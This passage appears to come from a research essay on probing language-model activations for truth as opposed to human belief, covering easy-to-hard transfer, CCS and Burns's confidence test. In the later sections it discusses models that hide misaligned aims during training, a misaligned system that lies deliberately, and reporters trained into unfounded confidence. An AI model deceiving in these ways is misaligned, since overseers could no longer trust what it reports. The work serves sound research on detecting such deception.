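Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 at detecting Bob's mode of answering on the first model. A signal for familiar human errors therefore may not reveal errors of another kind.

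### Prominent features that the labels never mention

The models learned Bob's rule through fine-tuning, whereas Canavan and colleagues used distractions that models already respond to. Their easy labels were also less informative, because the easy set consisted of statements that one number is larger than another. Labels on such statements don't show whether a probe would track the truth rather than a professor's opinion or a political slant.

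In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They tested several methods of identifying the correct one, including prompting, unsupervised probes and the probe fitted to number comparisons. They then picked one of the two solutions at random and made it stand out. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the solution had extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when it used a different tense, most stayed within 2.

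The professor's opinion is the closest of these to a human belief, and it did the most damage, but it is still stated in the prompt, like Alice's view of the film reviews. The experiment on the fact-checking website's statements is better because nobody had added the political leaning. The probe with easy labels sorted those statements by leaning, as did every other method except some ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes.

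The result was similar for comments on news articles. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked the comment's toxicity about as closely as its sexual explicitness, or more closely.

Easy labels did much better on another task, recognising sequences of ten computer commands that download and run malware. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe fitted to number comparisons scored 0.87, while methods fitted to the commands themselves scored no higher than 0.75 when at least 99% of their training examples were harmless. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the number-comparison probe scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 if half of its training examples were malicious.

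Some of the 0.87 may come from a difference in style that probably existed between the harmless and malicious sequences. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the harmless sequences and none in the malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues also chose the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems. That requires knowing the correct answers, which a researcher wouldn't have for uncheckable questions.

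Canavan and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches, for example by fitting one probe to both the easy labels and the CCS loss on the hard questions. This sometimes helped, but no method dealt reliably with prominent features, lopsided training sets or questions that have no right answer. They conclude that earlier tests probably made these methods look better than they are, because the test questions lacked such complications.

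### When the questions themselves get harder

The experiment with the professor changes what competes with truth. In other experiments, nothing competes with truth and only the difficulty of the questions increases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* did this with statements about cities. Probes fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts, at least in the later layers. They did poorly when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names.

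Training on a slightly harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe fitted to lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe fitted to lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations contained the information, but the probe fitted to the easier task didn't detect it. Similarly, a probe fitted to arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. The arithmetic failure is harder to interpret because the activations for true and false statements with several operations overlapped heavily, so the model may not have computed which were true. Harder statements were also longer, and none of the models had more than nine billion parameters.

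A more drastic failure occurred in the early layers. From layer 4 of one model, a probe separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but until about layer 10 its results on negated statements were almost perfectly reversed. Testing a few negated statements would have exposed this, but testing more affirmative ones would not.

Probes may transfer better in stronger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes fitted to affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in the weakest model and on all six in the strongest. Transfer counted as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, a low threshold because 0.5 is chance level. The paper also reports that probes fitted to simple statements generalised well to question answering.

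Bhandari and colleagues compared several kinds of probe in three models, first on familiar trivia and then on questions about obscure people and things. In one 3-billion-parameter model, a small neural network did best on the trivia, scoring 0.79, and difference in means did worst, scoring 0.54. The order was reversed on the obscure questions, where the network scored 0.57 and difference in means scored 0.67, so choosing by the trivia scores would have meant picking the worst probe for the obscure questions. In the two other models, the network was the best choice on both sets of questions.

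The reversal may partly result from how answers were marked. Models often responded to the obscure questions by asking what the user meant, and the automatic marking counted this as a wrong answer. A probe could therefore score well by recognising requests for clarification.

Simplifying a probe can also hurt it more on hard questions than tests on easy ones show. In another of the models, Bhandari and colleagues let the network use only the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. It kept 85% of its advantage over chance on the trivia but only 56% on the obscure questions. With 16 directions, it kept 72% on the trivia but no longer did measurably better than chance on the obscure questions.

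Bhandari and colleagues added "True" or "False" after the model's answers, so that the word correctly described half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. They trained probes to detect whether the word was right, which a probe can't do from the length or style of the answer. Probes with ordinary labels did better on trivia in two of the three models, but the probes trained this way did better in five of six tests on other questions. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

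All of these studies need a definition of "hard", and the definition affects the result. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. In their formula, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

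so it has an even chance when the two are equal. They sorted each of six sets of questions into ten levels and fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The benefit was greatest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the distance grew. At large distances, fine-tuning sometimes left a model worse than it had been before. They contrast this with a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, which found training on easy questions almost as good as training on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so their result carries over to probes only by analogy.

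Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly had little relation to estimates of how hard questions were for models. The number of steps correlated with estimated difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Questions that are hard for models may therefore be a poor stand-in for questions that people can't check.

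### When the rival is a user's belief

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* comes closest to testing truth against a human belief. A model first answered a science or mathematics question by itself, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. In the test cases, the model gave up its original answer and agreed with the user. In the comparison cases, the same user favoured a different answer and the model kept its own.

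Probes fitted to ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases, so they barely detected when the model was giving way. A probe fitted to all the kinds of truth and lying together, including labelled examples of this kind, did well on all of them. As in Jayabahu's game, there was a signal that worked on every kind of case, but labels from the unproblematic cases weren't enough to find it.

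Training a model as a chatbot made the transfer worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes fitted to four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it on the cases of giving way. A probe that passed its tests needs testing again if developers retrain the model.

The study also found a formula that explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transfers from one data set to another. The formula compares the directions of two probes, one fitted to each data set, and gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more. One of the probes has to be fitted to labelled examples from the new data set, so the formula can't predict transfer to questions without labels.

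### What the held-back answers leave out

Mallen and colleagues' models differ from the worrying case in several ways, most of which probably make probing easier. Bob's errors follow a single rule for each task, and his name in the prompt marks when that rule applies, whereas nothing in the SmartVault prompt would mark the scenes that people judge wrongly.

Mallen and colleagues describe the harder case but left it to future work. A model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track truth but gives false answers only on questions that people can't supervise. Neither labels on easy questions nor changes to the prompt would then reveal the mechanism. The no-overlap argument is about this case.

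The fine-tuning also gave the models correct answers for Alice at every level of difficulty, and only the probes were restricted to easy questions. This may have strengthened the signal that the probes later had to find. Such fine-tuning would be impossible on questions whose answers no one knows.

People can also easily check the answers to the hard questions. Anyone with an atlas can find out whether a small town is in the Northern Hemisphere, so even perfect transfer from easy to hard questions wouldn't rule out that the probe detects what informed people would conclude.

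A human-belief candidate would also be harder to separate from truth than Bob's rule is. Fine-tuning added Bob's rule to a finished model within a narrow task, whereas a model would learn what people believe throughout training, from the same text as the facts, and those beliefs would match the facts on most subjects. The activations for human beliefs and truth might therefore overlap much more than those for Alice's and Bob's answers do. Nobody has measured this overlap, but Sturgeon and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for truth and past beliefs, which gives some hope that it is small.

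Mallen and colleagues doubt that their finding extends to every character a model can imitate. A model has limited capacity, so it is unlikely to represent what Jennifer Aniston knows while it processes a text about something else. If that signal is absent, researchers can't mistake it for truth. But this gives little protection against a signal for what people in general believe, because that signal helps predict far more text.

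Mallen and colleagues suggest a more realistic version, in which a model learns from human feedback that contains errors and nothing in the prompts shows which feedback is reliable. A researcher would fit the probes to trustworthy labels and test whether they detect when the model repeats one of the errors. The mathematical results of 2026 could provide a harder test, in which a researcher chooses between two probes using routine mathematics, then checks whether the chosen probe was right about statements that most experts had got wrong. Only a few such statements exist, and the test requires a model that had reached the right answer before the experts did.

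## Using confidence where no one knows the answer

All these experiments require somebody to have the correct answers. If the no-overlap claim holds, nobody can check any of the disagreements. Burns proposed a way to choose between the two candidates even then, by comparing their confidence.

If you ask people a question that nobody has worked out, they should say they don't know, so a human-belief candidate should give a probability of about 0.5. A model that surpasses people may have worked out the answer, and its truth candidate should then give a probability close to 0 or 1. The researcher picks the candidate that stays confident, without needing to know whether its answers are right. Here are made-up probabilities of "yes" for five such questions:

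| Question | Truth candidate | Human-belief candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Does this untested compound block that enzyme? | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Did the same scribe write these two unsigned tablets? | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Will this new alloy crack at −50 °C? | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Does this gene affect when the plant flowers? | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Is this star older than its neighbour? | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The truth candidate's probabilities differ from 0.5 by 0.45 on average, and the human-belief candidate's by only 0.03. The two give opposite answers only on the last question, so the test barely depends on disagreements.

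Confidence could even rule out a candidate that tracks the best understanding people could ever reach, which no label can do. If the model has information beyond that understanding, the truth candidate should have high confidence about it and the other candidate should not.

### Choosing the questions

A reader called Ansh objected that people are often confident when they are wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. Someone who watches a well-doctored video of the SmartVault is sure that the diamond is there. The human-belief candidate might give this a probability of 0.98 and the truth candidate 0.02, so the two would be equally confident.

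Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people are known to have no real opinion. Ansh agreed that this might "just work". In the example of the 1,000 questions, the researcher would use the 200 on which the labellers had no view and leave out the 100 they confidently got wrong.

This answers the objection, but the researcher now chooses a probe on questions about alloys and stars, which leave people unsure, and wants to use it on doctored videos, which fool them. The choice could fail to carry over for the same reasons as a choice made on easy questions.

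Controversial questions are also a poor choice. If half the experts are sure of "yes" and half are sure of "no", a candidate that represents average opinion gives 0.5, but one that represents either camp's opinion gives a probability near 0 or 1. Questions that nobody has considered are safer.

Ansh was also concerned about a model that conceals its aims and behaves well only because it is being trained. Once the model is deployed, its activations might contain only what a human simulator would believe. Ansh thought this was close to a worst case, but wanted a check during training to prevent it. If the activations contain only the simulator's beliefs, there is no truth candidate to find. At best, no candidate would be confident on the hard questions, and the researcher should then reject them all rather than pick whichever is slightly more confident.

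A model may also have the relevant knowledge without connecting it to sentences. Burns gave the example of MuZero, a program that plays board games better than any person but has no language to express what it has learned. Burns and colleagues say that CCS requires a model that can evaluate whether a text is true and does so while processing it. If the model hasn't evaluated a claim, the truth candidate may also be near 0.5.

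### How training can remove the uncertainty

The CCS loss penalizes the uncertainty that the test relies on. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts of a pair has a loss of 0.25 on that question. If people have no view on 200 of 1,000 training questions, a human-belief probe that gives 0.5 on those questions adds 0.05 to its average loss. A probe that gives the same answers on the other 800 but makes arbitrary, confident guesses on these 200 adds nothing. Such a probe exists by the theorem of Farquhar and colleagues, though it may not be linear.

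Even a probe that keeps the same direction can become more confident, because its confidence depends on the size of its weights. Suppose a human-belief probe's raw score, before the function $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, is 2 on a typical easy question and 0.1 on a hard one. If training makes all the weights 30 times larger, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
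|---|---|---|
| Original weights | $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ | $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.52$ |
| Weights 30 times larger | $\sigma(60) \approx 1.00$ | $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ |

If the probe's raw score for the opposite answer is −0.1, the larger weights reduce its loss on the hard question from 0.23 to 0.002, so the CCS loss favours them even though the probe has learned nothing new about the question.

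A simple precaution is to train both probes only on questions that people can answer, leave them unchanged, and compare each probe's raw scores on hard questions with its own scores on easy ones. In the example, the ratio is 20 to 1 whatever the size of the weights. Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS probabilities to later work. Low confidence can also mislead. Farquhar and colleagues mention a modified version of CCS that was more accurate even though its probabilities clustered around 0.5.

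Different kinds of uncertainty can also produce the same final score. If people have no view on whether a compound blocks an enzyme, a signal for "people believe this" should be low for both "Yes" and "No". If it gives 0.05 to each, the final score is the average of 0.05 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.5. But the two probabilities are far from adding up to 1, so the signal is not truth-like on these questions, and CCS would tend to avoid it. The researcher should therefore look at the two probabilities separately.

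### What people would guess if pressed

A model may instead represent what people would answer if they had to choose. Exams, quizzes and polls often force people to choose, and predicting their answers helps to predict text. Most untested compounds don't block a given enzyme, so a chemist who knows nothing about a particular compound might put the chance that it does at 2%. A candidate that represents the chemist's guess would be as confident as the truth candidate.

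Comparisons avoid this problem. If a researcher asks which of two compounds binds more strongly and lists them in random order, neither answer is more likely in advance. But people may still share a hunch, for instance that the larger molecule binds more strongly, and the model could learn to predict that hunch.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, includes questions labelled unknowable. On these, models typically stated a confidence of 25%, the test's floor for "I don't know", but were right far more often than that. The human tester was also somewhat underconfident. So guesses can still follow a pattern when people or models report having no idea, and a researcher can't rely on such reports to find questions on which every human-belief candidate will be near 0.5.

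### A candidate for what a misaligned system would say

Another candidate on Burns's list is what a misaligned AI system would say, meaning a system with aims its developers didn't intend. Such a system could know as much as the model does, so its answers to the hard questions would be just as confident.

Burns sketched a different test for this case. Suppose the researcher has both candidates but doesn't know which is which. If the truth candidate is right, the two disagree exactly where the misaligned system would lie. Burns hypothesizes that a system has to keep track of its lies to lie deliberately, or that researchers can make the simulated system keep track of them. If so, the representations behind the misaligned candidate should contain a signal for when the system is lying. The researcher trains one classifier on each candidate's representations to predict where the two candidates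 disagree. If one classifier is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, the first probably belongs to the misaligned candidate.

Burns offered this only as a rough sketch. One difficulty is that both candidates are signals in one model's activations, so it isn't clear which representations belong to which. The researcher could prompt the model to simulate each system separately. But a simulated honest expert on deception might also represent when a liar would lie, and the two classifiers could then do equally well.

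The sketch also doesn't help with candidates that are sincerely wrong, because people who are mistaken don't keep track of their mistakes. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* imagines many superhuman viewpoints. Each could be wrong without lying and confident where people are unsure, and so would pass both of Burns's tests.

Developers also shouldn't use these tests as training targets. If they reward a reporter for confidence on questions nobody can answer, the reporter can learn to be confident without being right. Another reader said more generally that a method based on incidental properties of a model may fail once somebody optimises against it. Burns agreed, but thought access to a very capable model's honest answers would be valuable even without such optimisation.

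### Questions with no right answer

Burns's test assumes that a probe is confident because the model has an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested a related assumption by mixing school mathematics with political claims about what ought to be done, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct mathematical solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims, which have no factual answer.

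They measured how much of the overall variation in scores came from the mathematics. Let $G$ be the scores on mathematics, $P$ the scores on political claims, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ their averages. The relative confidence is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

If the mathematical scores are 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, in equal numbers, their variance is 1. If the political scores stay close to 0, with a variance of 0.04, the relative confidence is 0.5/0.52, or about 96%. If the political scores vary as much as the mathematical ones, around the same average, the relative confidence is 50%.

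In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, every method that was unsupervised or used easy labels scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the two averages are equal, 60% means the mathematical scores were only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. A method could therefore be good at mathematics and still give almost as confident scores to claims with no right answer.

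The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the mathematics from the politics, which also lowers the measure because it puts the two averages far apart. One prompting method repeatedly gave the model its own earlier answers as examples. It did well on the mathematics but ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct, according to the summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Its confidence in those answers seems to have come from a political opinion, the sort of rival that Burns's test should exclude.

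A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did well, so the activations contained enough information to treat the two kinds of claim differently. A researcher can supply such targets without knowing the answer to any hard question, because people can often easily recognise that a question has no factual answer. But the probe may have learned only to give 0.5 to anything political. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text differ more than is realistic and that some methods relied on this difference.

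The experiment also doesn't test Burns's proposal directly. People can solve school mathematics, and many have firm political views, so neither set contains questions that people can't answer but the model can.

### Whether a probe's confidence reflects knowledge

Questions about things that don't exist are a cleaner check on false confidence, because neither people nor the model can have any information about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ordinary true and false statements and on statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

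Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently labeled the invented statements true or false, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a procedure that let the probes abstain. The procedure gives each statement a set of plausible labels, and they counted the statement as "neither" unless the set contained only "true" or only "false".

They also trained a probe with three possible answers: true, false and neither. It did much better and carried over better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, and the models had a separate signal for "neither". A one-dimensional scale from false to true has no separate position for statements the model has no information about, so they can get any score.

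A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it may mean the model is uncertain or that the probe can't detect the relevant information. A truth probe that stops working on unfamiliar subjects would therefore look like a human-belief probe in Burns's test.

These results suggest adding two control groups, easy questions and questions about invented things. The expected patterns are:

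| Candidate | Easy questions | Hard questions the model can answer | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | confident | confident | near 0.5 |
| Human belief | confident | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| What people would guess if pressed | confident | often confident | often confident |
| Probe with inflated confidence | confident | confident | confident |
| What a misaligned system would say | confident | confident | near 0.5 |

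The last column helps expose guesses and inflated confidence, but the misaligned candidate has the same pattern as truth. A probe might also pass by responding to unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say researchers still need to test whether invented names are a good substitute for real facts that a model hasn't learned.

A probe can also directly estimate how likely the model is to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running each question 50 times and training a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers. If the model is right on 40 of the 50 runs, the target is 0.8. This target is closer to what Burns's test needs than a true-or-false label, but training still requires knowing the correct answers, so the probe is useful on uncheckable questions only if it transfers to them from checkable ones.

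Asking the model how confident it is would be simpler, but may measure something else. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a model was calculating from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the result looked plausible.

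A probe's score can also depend on which answer the model has committed to. *Not One Belief* fitted a truth probe to a model's first answers, then tracked the unchanged probe's scores after the user replied. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores moved with the answer the model kept. A researcher running Burns's test should therefore read the activations before the model has answered or anyone has argued with it.

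Rewording the questions may help detect unfounded confidence. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) compared several measures of confidence in 29 language models, most of which were overconfident about facts. The best-calibrated measures accounted for whether a model's answer changed when they rephrased the statement. These measures used the models' outputs, but a researcher could do the same with probes. If a candidate gives 0.95 for one wording and 0.10 for another with the same meaning, its confidence on that question is weak evidence. However, this check could miss a widely shared hunch, because the candidate might give the same confidence for every wording.

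When sealed answers exist, such as the results of finished medical trials, the researcher can check a candidate's confidence against them. A candidate might give its answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 questions on which people had no view. If it is well calibrated, it should be wrong about five times. If its confidence comes only from large weights and its answers are arbitrary, it will be wrong about fifty times.
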